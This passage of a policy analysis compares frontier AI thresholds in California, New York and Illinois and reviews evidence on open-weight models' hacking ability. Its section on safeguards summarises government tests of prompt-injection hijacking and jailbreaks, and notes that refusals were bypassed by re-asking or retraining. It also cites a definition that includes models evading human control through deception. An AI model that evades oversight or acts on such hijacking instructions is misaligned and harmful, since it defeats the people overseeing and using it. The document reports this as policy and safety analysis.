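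Amendments of 5 September narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' objections. In a second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), the committee lists the changes. They raised the revenue line to 500 million dollars, dropped foundation models below the compute threshold, removed the audits planned from 2030 and cut the maximum fine from 10 million dollars to 1 million. They also replaced the Attorney General's power with yearly recommendations from the state's Department of Technology. For a developer with at least one model above 10^26 FLOP, the effect depended on its revenue:

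| Annual revenue | After the July hearing | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Below $100 million | No duties | Light duties |
| $100 million to $500 million | Full duties | Light duties |
| Above $500 million | Full duties, for all its foundation models | Full duties, only for models above 10^26 FLOP |

The September amendments slightly increased the burden on the smallest developers. Mid-sized firms benefited, as did the largest, which no longer had to account for their smaller models.

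Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. A year earlier he had objected to SB 1047 partly because smaller models might be just as dangerous as large ones. SB 53 imposes no duty to test or report on a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, regardless of its capabilities.

### What a developer below the revenue line still has to do

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), calls anyone who has trained a model above the compute threshold a "frontier developer", and one with more than 500 million dollars in revenue a "large frontier developer". A frontier developer below the revenue line has four main duties:

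- With each new or substantially modified frontier model, it publishes a transparency report giving the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, along with a way to contact the developer.
- It reports critical safety incidents on the same deadlines as a large developer.
- It makes no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models.
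- It does not silence or punish employees who work on safety incidents and report a serious danger, and it tells them about their rights.

The report required by the first duty probably takes a page or two. Only large frontier developers have to include the results of their risk assessments, so a small developer can leave out whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. The incident rule is also narrow. Theft of a model's parameters counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a start-up might not have to report a theft until somebody was hurt.

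The act's fines, up to 1 million dollars per violation, apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that never publishes its report breaks the law but faces no fine under it. The employee protections are easier to enforce because an employee who wins a lawsuit can recover attorney's fees. They also reach further than the rest of the act, covering danger from any of the developer's foundation models, including those below 10^26 FLOP.

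A firm that fine-tunes someone else's model is outside the act unless it uses more than 10^26 operations itself, because the definition of a frontier developer depends on the computing power that "the person has used". This is far looser than SB 1047's 10 million dollar line for fine-tuning or the Commission's one-third rule. New York eventually adopted the same definition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only host others' models or build applications on them are not frontier developers there.

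### New York's distillation clause

Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2025, two months after DeepSeek released R1. His draft, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), defined a "frontier model" as either a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above 100 million dollars, or a smaller model made from such a model by "knowledge distillation". The version that the legislature passed in June, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), limited the distillation clause to distilled models whose own final training run cost more than 5 million dollars. DeepSeek reported a similar cost for V3's main run, though the bill contains no explanation of the figure.

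The clause would have reached almost no small firm, although it appears to address cheap, capable models. The duties fell only on "large developers", defined as those that had spent more than 100 million dollars in total on training frontier models. Anyone who had trained an undistilled frontier model had already spent that much, because the definition of such a model required it. The spending test therefore mattered only to developers that had trained only distilled models. It exempted them until their total spending passed 100 million dollars, for example by training fifteen models at 7 million dollars each.

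The clause also required the teacher to have passed both 10^26 operations and 100 million dollars in training cost, which excluded students of R1 and students of other students. Few models had passed 10^26 FLOP even by 2026, and a firm that buys answers from a rival's model often can't find out how that model was trained. The bill defined distillation as a form of supervised learning, in which a model trains on examples of the right output. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, which this definition would probably not cover.

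The clause would have had more effect on large companies. If a company distilled a small, fast model from its own frontier model, and the small model's training run cost more than $5 million, the company would have had to write a safety protocol for the small model as well. It could not have released that model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which the bill defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage.

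### How New York came to adopt California's definitions

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating an amendment with the legislature. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), lawmakers introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026 and she signed it on 27 March. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The stated aim of the change was a "unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", according to National Law Review. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that Hochul had threatened to replace the bill with California's text or veto it, and that Alex Bores, its sponsor in the Assembly, negotiated a compromise that kept some of the original. The negotiators also cut the maximum fines from 10 million dollars to 1 million for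 a first violation, and from 30 million to 3 million for later ones. Hochul had reportedly wanted a flat 1 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the original article. The new article has no distillation clause, no cost test and no ban on releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk. It defines a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer as California does. New York remains stricter than California in a few respects. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and large ones must file a disclosure statement with a new state office and pay for the office's work.

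Several law-firm notes mix the two versions. *New York's RAISE Act* (Eden, 2026) and the National Law Review both combine the old distillation clause with the new revenue test, and both seem to have appeared before the amendment was final. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation, but the statute allows $3 million for repeat violations.

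Uniform definitions save developers from counting the same model in two ways. That is a reason to copy California whether or not distilled models are dangerous, and it would have been an equally good reason to copy a better distillation clause. Uniformity also means that the states no longer test different solutions, and that a model outside California's definition is also outside New York's.

### Illinois and the audits

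Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the act closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the California and New York laws and splits the transparency report the same way. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that every frontier developer publishes the basic facts about its model, while large ones add summaries of their risk assessments. Large developers have 72 hours to report an incident, as in New York, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

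Illinois differs from the other two states mainly in requiring yearly independent audits, which begin on 1 January 2028. New York and California both considered audits but dropped them. New York's first draft required them from the start, and California's July text required them from 2030, to give the young industry of AI auditors time to grow. Illinois gives the industry about eighteen months.

Only large frontier developers need an auditor. Under New York's first draft, a start-up with little revenue and a sufficiently large model would have had to pay for one too. A revenue test makes the most sense for expensive duties like auditing.

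### Who is covered

The table applies the three texts to DeepSeek and to invented developers. "Light duties" means the duties of a frontier developer below the revenue line. The table assumes a price of 2 dollars per chip-hour, as before, and that the models are available in New York.

| Developer | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek**, with V3 (3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about $5 million) and R1 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
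| **Start-up** with $20 million in revenue and a model of 2 × 10^26 FLOP (about $225 million) | Full duties | Light duties | Light duties |
| **Firm with $1 billion in revenue** whose only strong model is a $7 million student of a rival's frontier model | Not covered, because it has spent less than $100 million on frontier models | Not covered | Not covered |
| **The same firm**, if it also trained the teacher | Full duties for both models | Full duties for the teacher only | Full duties for the teacher only |
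| **Private university** with $2 billion in revenue and a research model of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP (about $134 million) | Exempt | Exempt in New York State; full duties elsewhere | Full duties |

DeepSeek falls far outside all three texts. V3's main run cost slightly more than the 5 million dollar minimum for distilled models, but that clause covered only models distilled from a frontier model as the bill defined it, and there is no good evidence that V3 was. DeepSeek would also have needed to spend 100 million dollars on such frontier models. The 1.6 billion dollars in servers that SemiAnalysis estimated would not have counted toward that total, because the bill counted only final training runs.

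The start-up is the only developer in the table that the original RAISE Act treated much more harshly than the later texts did. A first violation could have cost it 10 million dollars, half its yearly revenue. But it had just spent about 225 million dollars on a single training run, so its revenue is a poor guide to what it could afford.

The case in the university row is unlikely, since few universities could spend 134 million dollars on one model, and the models they usually train are below every threshold. But California has no exemption for academic research, and "annual gross revenues" would presumably include income from tuition and hospitals. New York's amended exemption covers only accredited institutions in the state and Empire AI, a public research consortium.

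### The case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan published their argument for entity-based rules in June 2025, a month before California's committee added a revenue test. Their argument fits much of SB 53. A large developer's framework must cover who can access unreleased model parameters, how the company governs its own safety work and how it uses its models internally. These are facts about the company, so a trigger based on the company suits them better than one recalculated for every model.

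The states adopted only part of the idea, because a company's revenue matters only if it has a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. California's September amendments also removed one of the idea's advantages, which was that it covered small models from very large companies.

A small firm could build a dangerous model, and Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no good answer to this objection. A compute threshold would miss the same firm if its training run used little compute, so the objection applies to every size-based exemption and gives no reason to prefer a compute threshold to one measured in dollars.

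A better defence is that the largest developers will probably reach a dangerous ability first, so their tests can warn everyone else. California's legislators seem to have reasoned this way, since they wrote in the act's findings that the law should track the frontier and "alert policymakers" to serious risks.

This works only if the legislature acts on the warning before the capability becomes cheap. New York's act will take effect 21 months after Gounardes introduced it. If the cost of a given capability falls fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, one that cost 100 million dollars to train in March 2025 would cost about 9 million by January 2027. A required report from California's Attorney General to the legislature might have started the process sooner, but the September amendments removed that requirement.

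### Objections to the revenue line

Few firms would gain much by holding their revenue just under 500 million dollars to avoid the heavier duties, though some people worry that a firm will do this. Suppose the full duties cost 2 million dollars a year more than the light ones, and the firm makes a 20% profit on its sales. Giving up 10 million dollars of sales would cost it 2 million dollars of profit, so staying under the line pays only for a firm that expected sales between 500 and 510 million dollars.

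Moving revenue to another company is a more realistic tactic than forgoing it. Splitting the firm in two would not work, because the laws count affiliates' revenue. But a distributor or large minority investor is not an affiliate unless it controls the firm, so a start-up could license its model to a cloud company that earns billions from it and count only the licence fee.

The test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A start-up that earned $50 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would keep the light duties until January 2028, even though its model might have been spreading fastest in 2027.

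A company's revenue may also have nothing to do with AI. A car maker that trained one model above the compute threshold would be a large frontier developer because of its car sales, even if its AI team were tiny. Covering the car maker is defensible if the revenue test is meant to spare only firms that can't afford compliance, but hard to defend if the test is meant to identify the developers with the most dangerous models.

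The most serious gap is well-funded firms with no sales, which owe only the light duties however large their models are. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to measure research spending, which would cover such a firm once it spent enough and would ignore car sales. Accountants would have to agree on what counts as AI research, which is harder than looking up total revenue, but research spending would be closer to what the legislators care about.

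None of these objections concerns models like V3. If California dropped its revenue test, DeepSeek would still have no duties under SB 53, because the compute threshold excludes it. Lowering the compute threshold alone would also do little, because a newly covered developer with less than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a page of basic facts but not test its model for dangerous capabilities.

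### California's yearly review

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature, but the department cannot change a definition itself. The first review is due by 1 January 2027.

The act limits what the department is likely to recommend. The department must keep "frontier model" applied to models at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" applied to "well-resourced" companies. A cheap model from a poorly funded firm fits neither description, even if it is dangerous. The department could still mention such models, because it has to assess recent evidence relevant to the act's purposes. But the act doesn't require it to propose a way of dealing with them, whereas the July text required the Attorney General to do so.

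The department must also consider whether developers can tell before training or release that the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute and revenue meet all three criteria fairly well. Measured capability is a poor way for developers to tell whether they are covered, at least before training, and meets the other two criteria only moderately, so the criteria favour keeping a size-based rule. The department must also follow any definition in federal law as far as it suits the act's purposes, and federal drafts of 2026 have themselves borrowed from the states.

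New York's review starts a year later and is less specific. From January 2028 the new office must publish a yearly report on safety incidents, with "recommended updates" to the act if it has any. The office can write rules to implement the act and consider requiring more information from developers. But the legislature wrote the 10^26 and $500 million figures into the statute, so the office probably can't lower them by rule.

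## 2025 to 2026: how capable and how dangerous models below the thresholds have proved

California's first review of its thresholds is due by January 2027, two years after DeepSeek released R1. By then the reviewers will have good evidence that models trained with relatively little compute can match the leading models of several months earlier. They will have less evidence of how much harm such models could do, and most of that evidence concerns hacking, which government institutes can test on simulated networks. Very little concerns biological weapons.

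### Which models fall below the thresholds

No regulator publishes a list of models below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. The best substitute is a table by Epoch AI, which estimates training compute and also scores models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single number that combines many benchmarks. Epoch marks each compute estimate as confident, likely or speculative. These are some notable models of 2025 and early 2026:

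| Model | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Closed | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | 150.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Closed | 3.3 × 10^25 | Likely | 142.0 |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | Closed | 1.5 × 10^25 | Speculative | 144.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Open | 9.7 × 10^24 | Likely | None given |
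| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | Likely | 148.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | Open | 4.9 × 10^24 | Confident | 140.8 |
| GLM-4.7 (Z.ai) | Open | 4.4 × 10^24 | Likely | 144.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | 4.2 × 10^24 | Likely | 146.5 |

A model's country of origin is a poor guide to which side of a threshold it falls on. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is Chinese and probably above the European threshold, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is American and well below it. If the speculative figure for GPT-5's training compute is right, one of the leading models of 2025 is below California's threshold, though OpenAI's own total under SB 53's counting rules could be higher.

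The scores also don't follow compute very closely. Kimi K2.5 came out about half a year after Grok 4 and scored about the same with roughly 1/86 of the compute. Error in the estimate for Grok 4 may explain some of the difference in compute, but only a very large error could explain all of it.

Epoch has no compute figure for several recent models, including Z.ai's GLM-5 and GLM-5.1, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and most of the closed American models. Its table also predates GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, the three open-weight models of summer 2026 that worried governments most.

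GLM-5.3's training compute is probably far below the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but it could be on either side of the European threshold of 10^25. According to *A Coding AI Started Teaching Itself To Hack. Its Makers Hit Pause* (2026), on the website of the security company Secure.com, the model has about 743 billion parameters and the same base model as its predecessor. If it uses 5.5% of its parameters on each token, as DeepSeek's V3 does, Z.ai would have needed about 41 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP and 410 trillion to reach 10^26. DeepSeek used 33 trillion for V4-Pro. Nobody outside Z.ai knows how much compute went into post-training, which adds to the uncertainty about the European threshold.

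Even the better estimates depend on what developers disclose. Epoch's figure for V4-Pro is identical to the one the Commission's formula gives, presumably because both start from DeepSeek's own numbers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that neither the EU nor Biden's order set up an independent way to verify reported compute.

Revenue is easier to check for Z.ai, which listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts its 2025 revenue at 105 million dollars, about a fifth of the American states' threshold of 500 million, and reports that it has doubled every year since 2022. (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US government's AI testing body.) If the doubling continued, Z.ai would pass the threshold in 2028. Since the state laws use the previous year's revenue, the heavier duties could apply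 in 2029 at the earliest, and only if Z.ai had also trained a model above 10^26 FLOP.

### How far they trail the leaders

For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and measured the time since the leading model was last not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from resampled benchmark results and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the leading model in at least 5% of the recalculations. The average lag was four months. It was six months under a stricter test that requires the open-weight model's score to be higher, which seems closer to what most people mean by catching up.

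Epoch compared open models with closed ones, not models below a threshold with models above it. For the first few months of 2026, though, the two comparisons probably give much the same result. The best open-weight model in Epoch's table seems to have been DeepSeek-V3.2 until late January and then Kimi K2.5 until at least early April, and Epoch puts the training compute of both below 10^25 FLOP.

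Epoch thinks its method may understate the lag. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for the public ones, and the leading laboratories don't always release their best models.

CAISI (2026) found a longer lag of about eight months when it tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro. It ran nine benchmarks in five fields and combined the results with a method from educational testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The probability that model i solves task j is:

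$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI converts ability into points, so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4-Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point gap means about 14 times the odds, so on a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

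The size of the gap varied a lot between tests:

| Benchmark | V4-Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics competitions (three tests) | 96–97% | 96–100% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 90% | 96% |
| Public software-repair tasks (SWE-bench Verified) | 74% | 81% |
| CAISI's private software test (PortBench) | 44% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 79% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive) | 32%, partly estimated | 71% |

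On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4-Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance, so it could not have chosen tests because V4-Pro did badly on them. But its result depends on how it weighted the tests. CAISI gave each of the five fields equal weight, so the single hacking test and the single abstract reasoning test together made up two fifths of the result, while the three mathematics tests, on which V4-Pro was nearly level, together made up one fifth.

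The newsletter Interconnects makes a similar complaint and adds that CAISI and Epoch both test coding with a simple loop and a fixed token budget, whereas developers train their models to work inside elaborate coding tools. Such tests could understate the ability of models on either side of the comparison, and it is hard to say which side they understate more.

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers only hacking. It reports results on 70 short tasks, ranging from exercises for people with no security background to problems for experts with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro did about as well as one released five months earlier.

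AISI also ran the models on simulated networks. It describes one in detail, "The Last Ones", which requires 32 consecutive steps across about 20 machines. AISI thinks this would take a human expert around 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and was not a leading model for hacking even when it was released. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few networks and can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

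Epoch's list of posts, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, adds a measurement from October for GLM-5.3. Together the estimates look like this:

| Tester | Model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
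| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The lag in hacking seems to have narrowed from the 6 to 10 months AISI measured for most of 2025, while Epoch's general lag rose slightly, from an average of three months between 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. I would not read a trend into either change. A lag of four to eight months is the safer summary.

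### What they can do in an attack

The leading models are now dangerous at hacking, so a model only months behind them may be dangerous too. In April 2026, AISI saw some of its largest jumps ever in hacking ability, from GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

The open-weight models are clearly weaker than Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In ExploitBench, a test built by Carnegie Mellon University researchers, a model gets a version of Chrome's JavaScript engine and the fix for a known flaw, and must build the most powerful attack it can. In CAISI's July assessment, Mythos Preview scored 57% of the available points, GPT-5.5 41% and the open-weight GLM-5.2 21%.

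Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, did better. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a score of 32% on the same benchmark, against 24% for GLM-5.2 in that round of tests. Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target machine, the worst outcome, while the leading models did so in about 20 of the 41 tasks.

On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which only four publicly released closed models had done before. The two institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if somebody told it to and gave it a way in. Real networks are harder to attack than the simulation, which has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a working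 route built in. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released K3's weights.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained it specifically to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. By Z.ai's own figures, it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch's figure of a six-to-seven-month lag suggests that this score overstates the model's ability.

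A test on real software is more worrying than either number. Epoch reported in late October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly 1,000 dollars each. The fixes were already public in Firefox's source code but had not yet reached users, and a victim would only have had to click once. Attackers have long studied fixes to find the flaws behind them, but now a model that anyone can download can do this work, and its training compute is very probably below the American threshold.

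In June, the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep had already rated GLM-5.2 about level with leading American models at investigating security incidents and finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Graphistry also suggested that the model might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Axios presents the claim as unconfirmed, and Z.ai did not respond to its request for comment.

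### Weak safeguards are a separate problem

Much of the reporting on Chinese models, such as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, is about how easily they give dangerous answers. This matters less to the case for lower thresholds than it may seem, because a model that gives poor answers to every question about explosives is less dangerous than one that gives a few good ones.

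CAISI tests the two things separately. NIST, its parent agency, summarised tests of DeepSeek's models in 2025, which trailed American models in both performance and security. The July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 is more mixed:

- **Hijacking.** An attacker hides instructions in something the model reads for its user. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks through emails, calendar entries and documents, and none succeeded. When an automated system searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.
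- **Openly malicious hacking requests.** GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 such requests, even when CAISI used the best of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals.
- **Building attacks step by step.** On ten ExploitBench tasks, where nothing in the request is openly malicious, GLM-5.2 never refused.
- **Sensitive biology questions.** GLM-5.2 answered more of them, in more detail, than the American models, though fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI scored whether it complied, not whether its answers were correct.

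Hijacking mainly endangers the people who use a model, and a frontier AI law would not be the obvious place to deal with it. Refusals matter for misuse, but in an open-weight model they only slow an attacker down. Anyone with the weights can train the refusals away, as CAISI and AISI both point out. AISI got past V4-Pro's refusals without any retraining, by asking again a few times.

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can monitor and ban users, so the model's danger depends on its safeguards as well as its abilities. Developers lose that control when they release a model's weights, and the danger then depends almost entirely on the model's abilities. A law that required small developers to add safeguards would therefore do little about open-weight models unless it also covered the decision to release them.

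### Biology

Developers of biological models have gone well past the separate threshold of 10^23 operations that Biden's revoked order set for them. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a non-profit in California, released Evo 2, a model of DNA with 40 billion parameters, trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters. By the Commission's formula, that is about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, less than a quarter of the European threshold. An earlier version, Evo, had 7 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion letters. That is roughly 1.3 × 10^22 operations, which is below Biden's threshold for biological models.

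In September 2025, researchers from the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used both models to design complete genomes for a virus that infects bacteria. They built about 300 of the designs, and 16 produced working viruses. The virus is harmless to people and has one of the smallest genomes known, and the researchers were experts with a good laboratory. Evo 2's developers had excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. The experiment is a long way from producing a weapon, but it shows that a model far below every general threshold can design a working virus.

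It is less clear whether chatbots help people without such training. In February 2026 researchers reported a randomised trial in which 153 novices tried laboratory tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use mid-2025 language models, and the others had only the internet. Four people with language models and five without completed the core set of tasks, which was the trial's main outcome, and the difference was not significant.

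With so few successes, the trial could have missed even a doubling of the success rate. It is decent evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but weak evidence against smaller effects. On Epoch's measure, the best open-weight models of early 2026 were roughly as capable as the models in the trial, so the result is some reassurance about them too. It is much weaker evidence about how much a model could help a trained biologist.

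### How long a fixed threshold lasts

The faster the compute needed for an ability falls, the sooner a fixed threshold stops covering that ability. If that compute falls by a factor of r each year, it falls tenfold in 1/log₁₀(r) years.

The rate is very uncertain. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year. The low end agrees with a 2024 estimate by Epoch researchers that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That interval alone puts a tenfold fall anywhere between 17 months and nearly four years. Barnett gives no margin of error for the sixtyfold rate. The two middle rates in this table are not separate estimates, only points within his range. The last two columns follow an invented ability that first needs 5 × 10^26 FLOP, Epoch's guess for Grok 4:

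| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall | Ability available below 10^26 after | Ability available below 10^25 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 1.5 years | 3.6 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 0.9 years | 2.2 years |
| 16 times | 0.8 years | 0.6 years | 1.4 years |
| 60 times | 0.6 years | 0.4 years | 1.0 year |

Epoch's table can support almost any of these rates, depending on which models are compared. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and DeepSeek's V3 beat it 21 months later with a sixth of that. This implies a rate of at least 2.8 times a year, and probably much more, since V3 was the better model. But Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5 within six months using about a ninth to a twelfth of the compute, which would be well over 100 times a year. The second comparison relies on a speculative figure for GPT-5. It also mixes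 progress over time with differences between developers, because a company racing to be first has little reason to limit its compute, while a follower knows what is possible and may be able to learn from the leader's outputs.

The table is somewhat optimistic, because a follower doesn't have to wait for algorithms to improve if the leader used more compute than it needed.

The first review of SB 53 will come 15 months after its signing in September 2025. In that time, the compute needed for a given ability would fall about fourfold even at the slowest rate, and nearly tenfold at six times a year. The threshold would have to fall as quickly to keep covering the same ability, as Barnett also argues, and each cut would bring in more ordinary models.

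### What early warning is worth

The argument that size thresholds give early warning depends on the largest developers reaching each dangerous ability first. The measured lags mostly support this for general-purpose models. On AISI's hacking tests, the most capable models have always been closed.

The defence is weaker for specialised models. A non-profit institute and a university produced the genome designs without a large AI company having to do so first. A follower could also pass the leaders in one dangerous skill by training for it, as Z.ai says it did on CyberGym.

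When large developers reach a capability first, the value of the warning depends on what people can do with four to eight months' notice. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything similar. Half a year is useful to a company that patches its systems quickly. But the Firefox result shows that publishing a fix can reveal the flaw to attackers, so organisations that take months to install updates would gain much less.

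Useful preparations in biology, such as vaccines and the screening of synthetic DNA orders, usually take longer than half a year. Legislatures are slower still. New York's 21 months are roughly three to five times the measured lag, so a warning helps mainly where the legislature has already given a regulator the power to respond.

Responding late is also much less useful once a model's weights are public. A frontier model may take 10,000 or more chips to train, but a handful can run it. Barnett considers the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the leading models within a year. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. That protection ends when somebody else releases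 a comparable model without requiring registration. Z.ai voluntarily held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, but two weeks is short even compared with the lag.

Governments can also test the follower's model directly, without any threshold. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leadership could not decide what to do. The two institutes published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 much sooner, a week after the model's release and four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. They had found that K3 could sometimes complete a network attack and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying, but Moonshot released the weights anyway.

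## 2026: triggers based on capability, and what they would cost small firms

In July 2026, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 could sometimes complete a whole network attack, but no rule imposed duties on its developer because of that finding. A capability-based trigger would do so, however little the model cost to train. How much the necessary testing would cost a small firm depends mainly on how legislators write the trigger.

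### What Newsom's working group advised

Governor Newsom's working group considered what a threshold should measure before California's legislators settled on revenue. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) distinguishes four options: the developer (its headcount or revenue), the cost of building the model (including training compute), the model's abilities, and its effects once people use it. It advises lawmakers to pick whichever fits the law's purpose. Headcount or revenue suits a law meant to protect start-ups, while test results suit a law against the misuse of dangerous abilities. The report compares thresholds based on test results to the American limit on lead in children's products, which depends on a laboratory test of the product.

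By that standard, a developer's size is a poor way to find dangerous models, and the group warned against using it. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek had shown that small organisations can build influential and possibly risky models, and that even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by ordinary measures such as headcount. They accepted training compute only as an easy first filter to find developers who deserve a closer look. SB 53 kept that filter but replaced the closer look with a revenue test.

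The group did not claim that capability tests were ready to replace it. Bommasani and colleagues called thresholds based on risk evaluations promising, but left open which evaluations are trustworthy enough to have legal consequences.

### Four ways to write the trigger

The most direct capability trigger is a list of dangerous abilities. President Biden's 2023 order contained one, and its better-known compute threshold was only a placeholder until the Commerce Department wrote technical conditions. The order's definition, reprinted in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, covered models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, or evading human control through deception. It also covered models that someone could easily modify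 to do these things, and a developer's safeguards did not exempt a model. But it applied only to models with at least tens of billions of parameters, so it would have missed the smallest models that DeepSeek distilled from R1.

Under a law like this, a developer finishes training, makes a copy of the model that no longer refuses dangerous requests, and runs the official tests on that copy. If a result crosses the threshold for any ability, the developer's duties under the law begin. Otherwise the developer files the results and releases the model. Every developer has to run the full set of tests, so this is the most expensive type of trigger for small firms with harmless models.

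A law can instead compare a model with the best ones available. The developer runs a published set of general benchmarks, combines the scores as the regulator prescribes, and checks how close the result is to the leading model's. The European standard of high-impact capabilities works roughly like this. The tests cost little to run, but they measure general ability, and a model that is dangerous today can fall outside the law because the leading models improve. SB 1047's abandoned capability clause would have avoided this shifting threshold by using a fixed reference, the performance of a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in 2024.

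Two-stage testing keeps the list of dangerous abilities but spares most firms the full tests. The developer would follow these steps:

1. Check whether the model, including any base model it builds on, took more than a low amount of training compute, such as 10^23 FLOP. If not, stop.
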